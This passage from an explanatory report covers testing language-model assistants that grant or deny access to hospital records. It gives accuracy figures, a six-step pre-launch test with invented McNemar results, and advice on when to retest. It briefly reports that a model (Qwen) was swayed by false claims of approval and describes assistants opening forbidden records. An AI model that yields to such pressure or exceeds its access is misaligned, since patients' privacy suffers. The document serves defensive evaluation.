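| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 11 (0.5%) | 26 (10%) |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 69% | 16 (0.7%) | 36 (14%) |

The models identified the sensitivity level correctly for 78–86% of documents. They were much less reliable at identifying who may read a document, which makes sense because the text often doesn't contain that information. You can tell from a clinical note that it concerns mental health, but not whether the clinic lets nurses read such notes.

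A single annotator's labels served as the standard, so some apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. But the models were also inconsistent. When each model labeled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions changed. A majority vote over the five rounds did not reliably help.

Thornton and colleagues therefore propose a compromise in which a model drafts the labels, a responsible person checks the list of permitted roles, and fixed software decides whether to release each document. They have not tested this proposal, which resembles the translation tools in which people review a model's rules before a policy engine enforces them. Labels for whole documents are also crude, since a note with both a diagnosis and a billing code must be released or withheld as a whole. Emergencies would still need a separate procedure.

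### A test before launch

An organisation that leaves any access decisions to a model can measure the effect of format on its own rules. For the hospital, the test would have six steps:

1. **Settle the right answers.** The hospital decides which of the 24 possible requests it wants to permit, including awkward cases such as the assigned physiotherapist.
2. **Write the same policy in each format.** Two people independently work out all 24 answers from each version. If their answers differ between versions, the policies differ in content and the comparison won't be fair. Every version should have the same default-deny clause.
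3. **Collect forbidden requests.** These should cover many staff, patients and phrasings. Some should include pressure, such as a false claim of approval, and some should come late in a long session, after compaction.
4. **Run every request under each format.** The model, settings, tools and records stay the same, and each request starts in a fresh session apart from any conversation that belongs to the test.
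5. **Check the tool logs as well as the replies.** If the assistant opens a forbidden record, that is a wrong permit even if it then declines to answer.
6. **Run a set of permitted requests too.** These measure wrong denials.

Because each format gets the same requests, the hospital can compare the results in pairs. Suppose it runs 300 forbidden requests under the informal text and the if-then rules, with these invented results:

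| | Refused under if-then rules | Granted under if-then rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Refused under informal text** | 286 | 2 |
| **Granted under informal text** | 10 | 2 |

The informal text led to 12 wrong permits and the if-then rules to four. Both formats had the same outcome in 288 pairs. Of the other 12 pairs, ten favour the if-then rules and two favour the informal text. If format made no difference, each of these 12 pairs would be equally likely to favour either format. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would then be 2 × (1 + 12 + 66) / 2<sup>12</sup>, or 3.9%.

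This calculation is the exact McNemar test, which Lee and colleagues used to compare their two model reviewers. A result of 3.9% would normally count as significant for a single comparison. But three formats make three pairs to compare, and a common correction for this lowers the threshold from 5% to 1.7%. The hospital would then have a reason to collect more data, but not yet clear evidence that one format is better.

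Even if the assistant gives no wrong permits in 300 independent trials, its true rate of wrong permits could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, the chance of seeing none in 300 trials would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, and 10,000 such requests would produce about 100 wrong permits. To bring that upper limit down to 0.1%, the hospital would need about 3,000 trials without a wrong permit.

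Here, "such requests" means forbidden requests like those in the test. If one request in ten is forbidden, the hospital's staff would make 10,000 of them in 100,000 requests. The hospital would also learn little about manipulation from a test with only plain requests, as Qwen's response to false claims of approval shows. The hospital should report separate rates for each kind of request, since an average could hide a serious weakness.

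The trials also have to be independent, which is difficult because the hospital has only 19 kinds of forbidden request. Making each request 16 times would give 304 results, but if the assistant handles one wording correctly, it will probably do so again. Sixteen repetitions therefore provide much less evidence than 16 different situations, though they can still show whether the same request sometimes gets different answers.

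### When to repeat the test

The hospital should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the system prompt, the access rules or how the software condenses long conversations. It should also repeat the test when it connects a new tool or data source or admits a new group of users. Any of these changes can affect what the assistant opens, even if the written policy stays the same. If a policy engine makes the decisions, the hospital should recheck the engine's rules whenever the policy or the data about roles and assignments changes.

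A regular schedule also makes sense, because the company behind a hosted model can change the model without the hospital noticing. A monthly run would be a reasonable start for an assistant with access to patient records, though none of these studies establishes an ideal interval. HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* likewise calls on organisations to evaluate their practices and strengthen safeguards as needed.

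Duke's procedures for Scout are a useful model for the routine. The system logs every use of a saved prompt and its response, so staff can re-evaluate prompts after a model change and identify users a fault may have affected. After one fault that could have left answers without supporting evidence, the developers added two automatic tests that run before every release. The hospital could likewise add a test for each wrong permit it discovers. It should keep the original requests so that results stay comparable, and add new ones each round so that nobody tunes the policy to a fixed set.
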